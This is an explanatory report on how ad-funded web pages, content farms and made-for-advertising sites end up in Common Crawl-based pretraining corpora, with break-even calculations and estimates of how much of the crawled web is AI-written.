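# How advertising shapes the web text that AI systems learn from

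## How ad-funded web pages become training data

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). It learns to do this mostly in pretraining, the first stage of training, when engineers run trillions of tokens of existing text through it and adjust it to improve its predictions. This text, called the pretraining corpus, includes research papers, encyclopaedias and computer code, but in the corpora whose contents are public, most of the text comes from ordinary web pages that anyone can open without paying.

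Many of the people who publish those pages make their living from advertising. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) paid annotators to inspect the websites behind three well-known training corpora. Nearly 4,000 of the sites that contribute the most text had significantly more monetised content, meaning ads or paywalls, than a random 2,000 from the rest. Decisions about ad space may therefore affect the text that models are trained on, even though people make them without thinking about AI.

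Suppose the owner of a household-tips website publishes a page on getting coffee out of a carpet.

### Selling the ad space

The ad trade calls any website owner a publisher, whether it is a national newspaper or one person with a blog. The publisher of the carpet page leaves gaps in it for ads. Some publishers sell these gaps directly to advertisers at a fixed price, but most digital advertising is now programmatic, meaning that software buys and sells the space automatically, one page view at a time. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority explained the mechanics in *Appendix M* of its study of online advertising.

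When a visitor opens the carpet page, several selling platforms receive a request to fill the page's ad spaces. A selling platform (supply-side platform, or SSP) sells space on behalf of publishers. It offers the space to many buying platforms (demand-side platforms, or DSPs), which bid on behalf of advertisers and the agencies that plan their campaigns. The buying platform's software compares the offer with its customers' campaigns, using information about the page and often about the visitor, and returns a bid. The selling platform ranks the bids by price and by any priorities the publisher has set. The winning bid goes to the publisher's ad server, a program that compares it with the winners from other selling platforms and with ads the publisher has already sold directly, then picks the ad the visitor will see.

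An ad exchange is the marketplace that runs the auction. Exchanges used to be separate businesses, but selling platforms have largely taken over the job, so the two names now often refer to the same company. Publishers used to offer each ad space to one selling platform after another until somebody bought it. Since about 2015, many have used header bidding, in which code on the page makes the visitor's browser contact all the selling platforms at once, and the extra competition raises the price.

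The four largest buying platforms had roughly 85% of the global programmatic ad market in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures from the data firm Guideline cited by PPC Land, a trade news site. Google's Display & Video 360 alone had 41%. Google also runs one of the main selling platforms.

Bidders state their prices as a CPM, or "cost per mille", which is the price an advertiser pays for a thousand impressions. An impression is one showing of one ad. At a CPM of $2, one impression costs a fifth of a cent. If the carpet page has five ads and each sells at that price, a visit brings in one cent before the platforms take their fees. The publisher makes a profit only if producing the page and attracting the visitor costs less per visit than what remains.

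The bid depends on who is viewing the page and where the ad will appear. Whether the stain advice works affects the price only indirectly, for instance if visitors stop coming or an advertiser avoids the site.

### Copying the page

Some weeks later a crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, may visit the carpet page. The most important crawler for public corpora is CCBot, which belongs to Common Crawl, a non-profit that has archived web pages since 2008 and lets anyone download the archive for free. Common Crawl's founder, Gil Elbaz, came from the advertising business. Google bought Applied Semantics, a company he had co-founded, in 2003 and built its technology into AdSense, Google's service for placing ads on other people's websites.

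Common Crawl releases a new crawl about once a month. For the August 2026 crawl, its crawler, CCBot, fetched 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains in two weeks (Common Crawl, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). About 0.7 billion of the page addresses were new to the archive.

No person reads the pages before they enter the crawl. CCBot gives priority to addresses with high harmonic centrality, a measure of how close a site lies to the well-linked core of the web. It is usually computed by counting the links on the shortest path to the site from every other site, then adding up the reciprocals of those counts. A site scores high if many others can reach it in one or two clicks, and zero if no other site links to it. So the carpet page has a better chance of being included if its site has attracted links, for whatever reason.

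The archive is also only a sample. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that the crawl generally takes a random selection of a site's pages, and that its crawler, CCBot, obeys robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner sets what crawlers may fetch. The sample seems to resemble the web that people visit. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, compared a billion tokens from a 2025 crawl with the million most visited websites and found a similar mix of languages and subjects, apart from less adult material and more German. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* points out that crawlers collect only publicly accessible pages, so sites with paywalls or logins are probably under-represented. If anything, this tilts the archive away from publishers funded by subscriptions and towards those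 funded by ads.

### Making a corpus

Common Crawl first stores a page's raw code, including the menus, cookie notice and ad slots. Developers have to extract the prose before they can train a model on it. *RefinedWeb*, a corpus that the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi built for its Falcon models, is a typical case. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes the aim as extracting only a page's main content and leaving out menus, headers, footers and ads. An ad-funded page therefore loses its ads but keeps the text that its owner published to attract people to them. A developer who reads the extracted text can no longer easily tell how the page made money.

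Developers then typically discard duplicates, text in unwanted languages, and text that fails quality tests. Many groups have published text filtered this way.

| Corpus | Maker | Source in Common Crawl | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Google | one crawl, April 2019 | 15.9 million domains |
| RefinedWeb | Technology Innovation Institute | crawls from 2008 to February 2023 | 33.2 million domains |
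| Dolma | Allen Institute for AI | crawls from May 2020 to June 2023 | 45.2 million domains |
| FineWeb | Hugging Face | 96 crawls | 15 trillion tokens |
| Dolma 3 (web part) | Allen Institute for AI | 104 crawls, up to December 2024 | 8.1 trillion tokens |

These corpora overlap a good deal. Longpre and colleagues counted 10.1 million domains that appear in all three of C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. The corpora also lean towards English. About 40% of Common Crawl's documents passed FineWeb's English filter, and *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a second corpus that starts from the other 60%.

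*Olmo 3* (2025), a report from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, gives the number of documents left at each stage of building the corpus for its Olmo 3 models. The process started with 252.6 billion documents. Rules about spam, length, repetition and language cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The final training mix drew on 3.15 billion, about one in eighty of the original documents. Any one distinct page had a better chance than that of being included, because repeated crawls collect the same page, and two thirds of the documents that passed the first rules were exact copies.

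If the carpet page gets through, it becomes a short run of tokens among trillions. The model usually trains on it once or a few times, and each time its predictions shift very slightly towards the page's wording and claims about coffee.

### How much current models depend on Common Crawl

Common Crawl pages supply 76.1% of the 5.93 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining mix. Other researchers still use that mix. *SwaFlow* (2026), which presents a suite of experimental language models, reports training on it in November 2026. Common Crawl says its data made up more than 80% of GPT-3's training tokens. It also cites a Mozilla Foundation study, which found that at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 were trained on filtered versions of its archive.

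Nobody outside the companies that build the strongest models knows how much of their training data comes from ad-funded pages. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) note in *The FineWeb Datasets* that OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers. Those crawlers may choose pages differently from public crawls, but they also collect pages from the public web, where many publishers earn money from advertising.

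The leading laboratories used to disclose more about their training data. OpenAI described GPT-3's mixture in 2020, and Meta's first Llama report, in 2023, named its data sources and the proportion sampled from each. Later Llama reports give only broad descriptions or shares by category, according to *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026), which checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. Between successive releases in the same family, the score fell in 11 of 24 cases and rose in six. None of the 27 releases that offered little beyond downloadable weights met the standard for breaking down the corpus by domain. The standard is strict, since only three of the 14 fully open releases met it. But *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) found similarly little disclosure in a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models,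 only one of which stated the data mixture, the number of tokens and the computing power together.

California and the European Union both require developers to publish summaries of their training data (Orr, 2026, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*). The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a common minimum for the EU summaries. The published summaries disclose little. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act public summary of training content* names the company's crawler, GPTBot, and describes the private data OpenAI got from third parties as spanning "a diverse set of domains and contexts". The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin assessed companies' published summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. Most providers acknowledged using Common Crawl but didn't specify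 which version. The template asks which domains a company crawled, but no provider listed the websites.

Most of these companies train on Common Crawl, but outsiders can't tell how much of it they use, or which pages. Anyone tracing the effect of ad-funded text on a model therefore has to rely on the open corpora and guess how similar the closed ones are.

### Ad-funded, low-quality and AI-written pages

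Junk, ads and AI text on the web overlap, and people often speak of them as one problem, but each has its own definition.

A page is ad-funded if its owner earns money by showing ads on it. Such a page may also be excellent training text. For example, a newspaper might run programmatic ads beside an account of a council meeting written by a reporter who attended.

Low quality is harder to define, but the makers of corpora tend to count text as worse if a model trained on it scores worse on standard tests. Penedo and colleagues found a clear case by accident when they removed from a 2013 crawl everything that also appeared in later crawls, which left about a tenth of its text. A small model trained on the remainder did worse than one trained on the text they had removed. In the remainder they saw more ads, badly formatted text and incoherent lists of keywords. A page can be low-quality without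 being ad-funded, for example if it contains only such a list and is on an abandoned site that shows no ads.

A page is AI-written if a language model generated or substantially edited its text. Authors seldom say so, so researchers estimate which pages are AI-written. Pew Research Center ran its sample of pages through an AI-text detector that scores each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), and counted every page that scored 0.2 or more. A help article that a model drafted and an engineer corrected, published on a software company's ad-free site, would probably count as AI-written, and it may be accurate and clear.

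The carpet page could easily belong to two of these groups. If a freelancer wrote it in ten minutes from other sites' tips and padded it to fit more ads, it is both ad-funded and low-quality, even though no AI was involved. Sites that publish large amounts of cheap text like this, mainly to make money from visits, are called content farms, and they existed long before ChatGPT.

The distinction affects which remedies can work. A change in the ad market can affect only the pages that ads pay for, and a detector of AI text will miss everything the freelancer wrote. A quality filter might catch the freelancer's page, but it would have to judge the text alone because the ads have already been removed.

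The advertiser pays for a person's attention on the carpet page, the platforms take a cut, and the publisher gets the rest. Common Crawl then copies the page without paying, and the developer who trains on it took no part in the ad auction, so nobody in the sale earns anything from the page's value as training text. A few large news publishers, such as *Le Monde* and the *Wall Street Journal*, have licensing agreements with OpenAI, but those are separate from the sale of ads. For other publishers, better stain advice is worth the trouble only if it brings in more visits. The question is how much this harms what models learn, and whether changing what advertisers pay for would improve it.

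## How an ad auction makes a cheap page profitable

Before commissioning the carpet page, its owner can estimate how much it is worth spending on it. The profit on one page over its lifetime is roughly

Profit = *V* × (*a* × *f* × *c* × *s* / 1000 − *t*) − *C*

*V* is the number of visits, *a* is the number of ad slots each visitor loads, and *f* is the fill rate, the share of those slots that are sold. Advertisers pay a CPM of *c*, and the publisher keeps a fraction *s* after the platforms take their fees. Bringing in one visitor costs *t*, which is zero if people arrive from a search engine, and making the page costs *C*.

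The part in brackets is the publisher's margin on one visit. Dividing the cost of the page by that margin gives the number of visits at which the page breaks even:

Break-even visits = *C* / (*a* × *f* × *c* × *s* / 1000 − *t*)

If the margin is negative, every extra visitor adds to the loss.

### Break-even at 2023 and 2025 prices

In January 2023 advertisers paid an average CPM of $1.21 in the open marketplace, where any buyer can join the auctions. The figure comes from Operative, an ad-software company. Digiday's *The programmatic open marketplace is faltering, but publishers see a bright spot* (2023) reported it, and MIT Technology Review's *Junk websites filled with AI-generated text are pulling in money* (2023) popularised it. Operative describes it as the price the advertiser pays, so the platforms' fees have yet to be deducted.

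Suppose the carpet page fills ten ad slots per visit, and the publisher keeps 60% of the money and pays nothing to attract visitors. One visit then earns 10 × $1.21 × 0.6 / 1000, or about 0.7 cents. The article breaks even after about 6,900 visits if a freelancer charged $50 for it, and after two visits if a language model wrote it for one cent.

One cent is a realistic price for a thousand words of text. They come to roughly 1,300 tokens, which cost about two thirds of a cent from a model priced at $5 per million output tokens. Images cost more. DoubleVerify's *Inside an AI Slop Factory* examines a network of AI-made slideshow sites whose operators accidentally left their code exposed. The operators paid 4 cents a slide, and an article had up to 56 slides, so it cost at most about $2.25. The 4 cents paid for an image model, according to PPC Land's *DoubleVerify exposes AutoBait, an AI slop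 network costing advertisers millions*. DoubleVerify sells protection against such sites, but the 4-cent figure comes from the operators' own code.

The 2023 price and the 60% share are out of date. The Association of National Advertisers (ANA), a trade body for large US advertisers, collects records of individual ad sales from its members. Its *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2025) gives an average open-market CPM of $3.48 for web and mobile ads between July and September 2025, and sellers kept 73.2% of what advertisers spent. The ANA's 2023 study, quoted in Adalytics' *Are Amazon and other ad tech vendors serving ANA members’ ads* (2024), found that CPMs were 25% lower on sites that exist mainly to show ads than on other sites. The table applies each set of prices to a page with ten filled slots and free traffic.

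| Prices | CPM | Publisher's share | Earned per visit | Visits to recover $50 | Visits to recover one cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 average, assumed share | $1.21 | 60% | 0.7 cents | 6,900 | 2 |
| ANA, July to September 2025 | $3.48 | 73.2% | 2.5 cents | 1,960 | 1 |
| The same, less 25% for a site built around ads | $2.61 | 73.2% | 1.9 cents | 2,620 | 1 |

The first two rows come from different datasets, so the gap between them doesn't show how fast prices rose. The ANA's members are large companies, and they probably buy better space than a small household-tips site can offer. Publishers' figures are lower. Pubstack, which makes ad-management software for publishers, put the average UK price at £1.30 per thousand impressions in the first quarter of 2026, according to ExchangeWire's *Pubstack’s Q1 2026 State of Programmatic Benchmark* (2026). That price is probably after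 fees. If so, ten filled slots earn 1.3p, and a £50 article needs about 3,850 visits to break even.

More recent prices are higher. PPC Land's *US programmatic CPMs gain 51% year over year, Databeat finds* (2026) reports that CPMs for US display ads (still or animated) rose 26.9% in a year, while the fill rate barely changed.

Publishers watch revenue per thousand page views, which combines the CPM with the number of ad slots and the share of them that sell. It can move much more than the CPM alone. The average open-market CPM fell by 14% between January 2022 and January 2023, but three publishers told Digiday that their revenue per thousand page views was down by 20% to 55%.

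These differences matter little to somebody publishing one-cent articles. An owner paying $50 a page has to choose subjects that will draw thousands of people, which might rule out the carpet page, but at one cent a page almost any subject will do. The same $50 pays for 5,000 articles, and if each gets only ten visits, they earn about $1,270 in total at the ANA's prices. The hard part is getting the visits. Krzysztof Franaszek, who founded the ad-research firm Adalytics, told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that some AI-written sites might draw a couple of thousand views a month and make just a few dollars. The formula gives a similar result, with 2,000 views earning $7 at the 2023 prices if each view shows five ads.

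### Sites that get their visitors free

A search farm is a content farm that gets its readers from search engines. It writes pages to match what people search for, so *t* is close to zero and writing is most of its cost.

Search farms existed long before language models. Demand Media, an American company founded in 2006, chose its subjects with software that combined popular search phrases with estimates of what advertisers would pay to appear beside them and how many competing pages already existed. *Wired* reported in 2009 that the company paid freelancers about $15 for a short article, with much of the work going to the how-to site eHow. At the 2023 prices above, a $15 article breaks even after about 2,070 visits. When Demand Media's shares began trading in January 2011, investors valued the company above the New York Times Company.

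A month later Google changed its ranking formula to demote sites with thin or copied text. Google said the update, which became known as Panda, noticeably affected 11.8% of searches in the United States. Demand Media lost search traffic over the following months, and its share price fell steeply. Panda cut the number of visits without changing ad prices or the cost of writing, and that was enough to make many $15 articles unprofitable. The same cut does much less harm to a page that needs only two visits to cover its cost.

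Search farms also try to get their pages into Google Discover, a feed of recommended articles in Google's apps and on Android phones. In Press Gazette's *French journalist who uncovered 4,000 fake AI news websites*, Jean-Marc Manach, who tracks AI-written news sites, says their owners hope to earn thousands of dollars a day if Discover picks up their stories. Google's AdSense places ads on the pages that readers open. According to The Media Online, specialists in search engine optimisation, the work of making pages rank well, launched most of these sites. At 2.5 cents a visit, earning $1,000 a day takes about 40,000 visits. A new site would struggle to get that many through ordinary search, but a recommendation feed can supply them even if nobody has heard of the site.

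### Sites that buy their visitors

An arbitrage site buys clicks and resells the visitors' attention to advertisers for more than the clicks cost. Ruben Schreurs of the media consultancy Ebiquity gives the simplest version in *Is Chumbox Economics Feeding The Industry’s MFA Problem?*, where a site pays an ad network one cent for a click, then earns two cents from the ads on the page. Made-for-advertising (MFA) sites, which are built to show as many ads as possible, usually work this way.

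The clicks often come from boxes of sponsored links under news articles. Advertisers spent $2.4 billion in 2022 on clicks from Taboola and Outbrain, the two best-known companies that run these boxes, and the companies passed about $1.6 billion to publishers and other partners. A newspaper can therefore earn money by sending its readers to an arbitrage site that competes with it for advertisers. Facebook may be a much larger source. Schreurs cites Chris Kane, founder of the ad-data firm Jounce Media, who thinks it is by far the largest.

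The margin on each visit now depends on *t*, which a page with few ads can't cover. At the price in the last row of the table, one filled slot earns the site about 0.19 cents, so the site needs six filled slots to cover a one-cent click and 16 to cover a three-cent click. Few people will read a page with 16 ads on one screen, so these sites spread a short article over many screens. The Margins' *Taboola, Outbrain and the Chum Supply Chain* describes one such page, from a site called Bob's Hideout, that had 32 slides with nine ads on each. A visitor who reached the end would load 288 ads. At the same price, nine ads earn about 1.7 cents, so the site recovers the cost of a three-cent click on the second slide.

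Sites can also replace the ads while the visitor is still looking at the page. In one test in Adalytics' study, one article showed a single person 2,117 ads for the tax firm H&R Block in less than an hour. On another such site, the supermarket chain Kroger paid about $5.49 per person reached.

The revenue estimates for real networks are rough but in the right range. Digiday's *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are fueling a new wave of MFA sites* describes a group of networks that together drew more than two million visits a month in early 2026. DoubleVerify estimated that one of them could make low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. If that network made $200,000 a year and received all the visits, it would earn about 0.8 cents a visit. It received only some of them, so it presumably earned more per visit.

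This business is older than AI text. Chris Tolles of the website Topix told Digiday that the "vast majority" of its visitors from Facebook came through ads it had bought there, and that revenue grew by nearly 50% in 2018. Well-known companies do it too. Forbes ran an arbitrage version of its site on a separate subdomain, which stretched 700-word articles over 34 slides, according to Forrester's *Adtech Is Losing The Plot On Made-For-Arbitrage (MFA) Sites* (2024).

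The ad industry's formula for arbitrage, according to AdExchanger, is ad revenue minus the cost of acquiring the user. It leaves out the cost of writing. Franaszek estimated in 2023 that content was probably less than 5% of the cost of running a made-for-advertising site, and concluded that replacing cheap foreign writers with AI would change little. If he is right about the costs, AI text helps search farms far more than made-for-advertising sites, because writing is search farms' main expense.

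Arbitrage operators have adopted AI-generated text anyway. The Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG), an industry body that fights ad fraud, analysed ad purchases with the ANA and defined "AI slop" as mass-produced, mostly AI-generated content with little human input or value to an audience. TAG (2026) found that 88% of the slop also counted as made-for-advertising. That label mostly reflects how a site arranges its ads, so some of those sites may not pay for their visitors. For a site that earns only slightly more per click than it pays, even a 5% saving could be a large part of its profit.

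Search farms and arbitrage sites probably reach training data at different rates. A search farm benefits from collecting links because they help it rank, and they also make Common Crawl more likely to fetch it. An arbitrage site gets almost all its visitors by paying for them, and Adalytics notes that some deliberately keep their pages out of Google and Bing. The crawler probably collects fewer of these pages than one would expect from their ad income. When it does collect one, the page may look respectable. DeepSee, a firm that analyses websites for advertisers, found that many such sites remove the ads when somebody arrives directly but show them to visitors who come through a link on social media, in search results or in a recommendation box.

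### Why the price doesn't reflect quality

Better writing costs more, which raises *C*. The publisher recovers that money only if the better page attracts more visits, keeps people looking at more ads, or sells its ads for more. An arbitrage site buys its visits, so the wording of the link matters more than the article. A search farm gains from quality, but only as far as the search engine can recognise it. The auction doesn't raise the ad price much for a good page, for several reasons.

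Ad buyers mostly bid to reach particular people. A shoe company can reach somebody who looked at running shoes yesterday on a newspaper's site or on a slideshow about celebrity haircuts, and the slideshow is often cheaper. The Carter Center, a US non-profit, worked with the McCain Institute to study ads on disinformation sites. It concluded that advertisers often don't know where their ads run, because the market is complex and the industry focuses more on data about users than on data about pages.

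*The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers* (2023) used 41.8 million ad impressions to compare premium publishers, which have edited content and a strong reputation, with sites that mostly carry unedited or user-generated material. Tracking visitors slightly lowered the average ad price on the premium sites, which fits the idea that a good site loses some of its advantage when ad buyers can follow its readers elsewhere.

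Ad campaigns run on too many sites for anyone to check them all. The average campaign in the ANA's 2023 study ran on 44,000 websites and apps, with a range of 3,627 to 222,534, according to Reed Smith's *ANA Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study*. In the ANA's 2025 data, the median advertiser used 26,025 sites and apps for web and mobile ads. Checking each for one minute would take a person almost eleven working weeks. Buyers who use fewer sites seem to waste less. ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) splits advertisers by how much of their money reaches ads that people can see on acceptable sites. The half that did better used 32,998 sites and apps, compared with 67,049 for the other half.

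Software checks ad placements with measures that are easy to automate. One is viewability, the share of ads that had a chance to be seen. Under the usual standard, a display ad counts as viewable if at least half of it is on screen for one second. Another is the rate of invalid traffic, which means visits by bots. A third is brand safety, the absence of subjects that advertisers dislike, such as violence. None of these measures depends on whether the article is accurate or well written.

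A slideshow with an ad always in view does very well on them. Peer39, a company that rates pages for advertisers, found viewability of 80% to 90% on AI-generated sites but little attention from readers, and MediaPost reports that buying software often steers money towards such pages as a result. TAG's comparison gives the clearest numbers:

| | AI slop | Clean sites |
|---|---|---|
| Ads that were viewable | 77.2% | 74.9% |
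| Invalid traffic | 0.05% | 0.32% |
| Cost per thousand impressions that passed the checks | $7.08 | $6.15 |

On these measures the slop was the better product, and advertisers paid 15% more for it.

Sales are harder to fake. Jounce Media found that ads on made-for-advertising sites were at least 50% less likely to be credited with a sale than the average internet ad. If those ads cost 25% less and produce half as many sales, each sale costs about 50% more. An advertiser who measured sales carefully would stop buying these ads. But many marketing departments have targets for viewability or the number of people reached, and cheap slideshows help them meet those targets.

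HispanicAd's *Gaming The Metrics* points out that ad-supported media can normally run only so many ads before the audience leaves. A company that buys a fresh audience every day doesn't have this limit, because it doesn't need readers to come back and its advertisers may not know their ads ran on its pages.

Advertisers can avoid much of this by paying more to buy through private marketplaces, where a publisher invites selected buyers to bid. The ANA's members put 65.2% of their web and mobile spending through these in the third quarter of 2025, at an average CPM of $7.73, more than twice the open-market price. Some of that premium pays for knowing who the seller is, so the market rewards reputation to a degree. But Adalytics found made-for-advertising sites inside private deals too, including some from an exchange that said it had removed them.

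### What economic models predict

Economists have long worried that ad funding weakens the incentive to invest in quality. The theory most relevant to content farms deals with cases where quality is hard to recognise. *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (Chujvo, 2026) describes a game between providers and readers. Providers choose how much effort to put into what they publish. Readers choose whether to search carefully for good content, which takes effort, or to accept whatever they come across. Each side's best choice depends on the other's, and more successful strategies spread.

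If readers can't reliably tell good content from bad, they gain little from searching carefully, so they stop. Providers then get no reward for making an effort, so they stop too, and high-quality content disappears from the model. If readers can judge quality well enough and effort is rewarded enough, good and bad content coexist, and their proportions shift as readers and providers respond to each other.

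In the model, readers choose and there is no ad auction, but the argument applies to advertisers too. They pay for the ads, and viewability scores do little to help them tell a good page from a bad one. The coexistence result is also closer to the actual web, where careful journalism and haircut slideshows both survive.

*Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026) analyses how a social network, streaming service or news organisation should combine charges to users with advertising, and how ads affect its incentive to invest in content. It leaves competition between platforms and strategic behaviour by content providers to later research. Those are the main features of the open web, so the results don't transfer easily to thousands of small publishers competing for the same searches.

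### The same auctions pay for journalism

Programmatic advertising also pays for a lot of text worth training a model on. The *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* sell space through some of the same ad systems that serve disinformation sites, the Carter Center found. Programmatic sales made up half of the *Guardian*'s US advertising business at the start of 2023, according to Digiday. Free dictionaries, weather services and recipe sites also rely on ads. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, told MIT Technology Review that banning these ad services would leave people with worse content and more paywalls.

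Advertising revenue also pays for good content, which is a good argument against abolishing the system. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026), a model of how AI answers affect publishers, assumes that new content grows in proportion to publishers' revenue and that better publishers earn more. The first assumption seems reasonable for news, where the money pays reporters. The second is true only where readers, search engines or advertisers can recognise quality, and the auction's own checks can reduce a better publisher's income. The *Guardian*'s head of US advertising blamed a fall in programmatic income largely on block lists, which advertisers use to keep their ads away from certain sites or subjects. Such brand-safety checks can keep ads off news about wars and crime while allowing them on a slideshow of haircuts.

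The formula also shows which pages become unprofitable first when ad income falls. Suppose a local paper spends $300 on a reporter's account of a council meeting. At the ANA's 2025 prices, with ten filled ad slots, the story needs about 11,800 visits to cover that cost, which is more than the adult population of many towns. If ad prices halve, it needs about 23,600. An article about the same meeting that a model wrote from the published agenda for one cent would still need only one visit.

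## How much of the crawled web is written by AI

A language model can write an article for about a cent, so one would expect much of the web to be AI-written by now. Four groups published estimates in 2026, ranging from a tenth to a half. Pew Research Center found signs of AI writing or editing on 10% of the English pages in a July crawl. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated 24% for pages in all languages a month later. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) put the figure at about 35% of newly published websites by mid-2025. The marketing agency Graphite estimated in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* that half of new articles are mainly AI-written.

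Most of this spread comes from what each group counted.

| | Pages counted | Text scored | Counts as AI if | Corrected for detector errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | English pages of any age | whole page, no stated minimum length | score of 0.2 or more out of 1 | no | 10% (July 2026) |
| Visokay and colleagues | pages of any age, in any language | main text, at least 500 characters | AI generated or edited the text | yes | 24% (August 2026) |
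| Dolezal and colleagues | newly archived English pages, one per website | longest paragraph, at least 100 words | AI generated or assisted the text | no | 35% (mid-2025) |
| Graphite | new English articles | whole article, at least 100 words | most of the text is AI | no | 50% (early 2026) |

All four rely on AI-text detectors, and a detector's mistakes can change the answer a lot.

### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

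Researchers choose how high a detector's score must be for a page to count as AI-written. Sensitivity is the share of AI-written pages that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of human-written pages that it doesn't flag, so a detector with 99% specificity wrongly flags one human-written page in a hundred.

The flagged pages are a mixture of correct and mistaken flags:

Flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

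Solving for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

True share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector flags 10% of pages and wrongly flags 1% of human pages (99% specificity). If it detects 90% of AI pages (90% sensitivity), the true share of AI pages is 0.09 / 0.89, or about 10%, because the AI pages it misses roughly cancel out the human pages it wrongly flags. If it detects only 60%, the true share is 0.09 / 0.59, or about 15%. If it wrongly flagged more human pages, the same 10% would imply a much lower true share.

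| Detector flags 10% of pages | Sensitivity 90% | Sensitivity 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity 99% | 10% | 15% |
| Specificity 95% | 6% | 9% |

False positives matter most when AI text is rare. He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, give an example in which 5% of websites are AI-dominant and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the others. Even if it catches every AI-dominant site, about one in six flagged sites is a mistake. In their own tests, their detector wrongly flagged a site that hosts the Bible. It looks for text that a language model can easily predict, and the Bible appears many times in models' training data.

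Researchers can measure specificity fairly well, because hardly anybody published AI text before 2022. If a detector flags a page crawled in 2019, it's almost certainly wrong. Sensitivity is harder to measure, since nobody has a large collection of real web pages known to be AI-written. Researchers have to generate text themselves or use existing test sets, and the results depend on which model wrote the text and how much a person edited it. Visokay's group tested a detector called Open Pangram on several sets of English text and found that it caught between 66% and 100% of the AI texts. If a detector flagged 10% of pages and had a specificity of 99%, that range alone would mean the true share could be anywhere from 9% to 14%.

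### An estimate for the whole crawl

Visokay and colleagues published the most thorough attempt to measure how much of the crawled web is written by AI in October 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages from half a million domains, using all 71 crawls that Common Crawl released between January 2019 and August 2026.

A random sample would have included too few pages from the best-connected websites to draw firm conclusions about them. So the researchers ranked the domains in each crawl by PageRank, a score that is high if many other high-scoring domains link to a site. They divided the ranking into six tiers and drew up to 20,000 domains per crawl. The top tier has only about 900 domains, including WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and Harvard, so they took all of them. They picked random pages from each selected domain, then reweighted the results so that each kind of page counted in proportion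 to its share of the crawl.

They kept pages whose main text, excluding menus and footers, had at least 500 characters, or about 80 English words. Only 58% of the pages Common Crawl had fetched were long enough.

Two detectors then scored the text. Open Pangram is a free model that the detection company Pangram trained on labelled examples of human, AI-edited and AI-generated writing. Binoculars, which needs no labelled examples, measures how unlikely a passage is according to one language model, then divides that by how unlikely a second model's predictions for the same passage are according to the first. A low result suggests that a machine wrote the text. The researchers used Binoculars only on pages with some English, because in tests it detected just 15% of AI text in other languages.

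To measure false positives, the researchers ran both detectors on 30 crawls from before 2022. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The mistakes clustered within domains, so site templates probably caused many of them. To check that the pages were human-written, they gave 20,100 of them to Pangram 4, the company's paid detector. Pangram 4 flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

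The Rogan–Gladen formula needs one fixed number each for sensitivity and specificity. Visokay's group instead used a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of plausible values for each and narrows them using the test sets, the old crawls and the new crawls together. The model estimates the AI share separately for each combination of language, page length, link tier and domain ending, and lets specificity vary across those combinations too. Uncertainty about a detector's accuracy therefore makes the final estimate less certain. The group also let each detector's accuracy change once, after 2021, because the web and the models used to write for it have changed since then.

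The model's estimates for August 2026 are:

| Pages | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| All pages | 23.6% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .net | 20.4% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| Most-linked tier | 11.6% |
| Least-linked tier | 27.5% |
| 300 words or more | 30.2% |
| Under 150 words | 15.2% |

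The groups differ in other ways too. For instance, .com pages are more often in English. When the researchers gave every domain ending the same mix of languages, lengths and link tiers, .com fell to 26.4% and .gov rose to 7.5%, so the gap narrowed but stayed wide.

The AI share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The two least-linked tiers contributed almost four fifths of the increase since 2021, only slightly more than their 70% share of the pages.

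### How far to trust the 24%

The model's 95% interval for the overall share is 22.9% to 24.4%. This is narrower than the evidence justifies because it is calculated assuming that the model's structure is right, and one part of that structure strongly affects the result.

If a detector flags more pages every year, either the web contains more AI text or the detector is getting worse at recognising human text, perhaps because people have started to write more like chatbots or because new page templates confuse it. The flags alone can't distinguish these explanations. Visokay's group assumed that the detector's accuracy changed once, and 15 versions of their model with this assumption estimated the AI share at 22.3% to 24.2%. A version with constant accuracy estimated 27.7% but fitted the data much worse. In a smaller trial, they let specificity (the share of human text the detector correctly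 recognises) drift from crawl to crawl. The estimate for the latest crawl then fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed.

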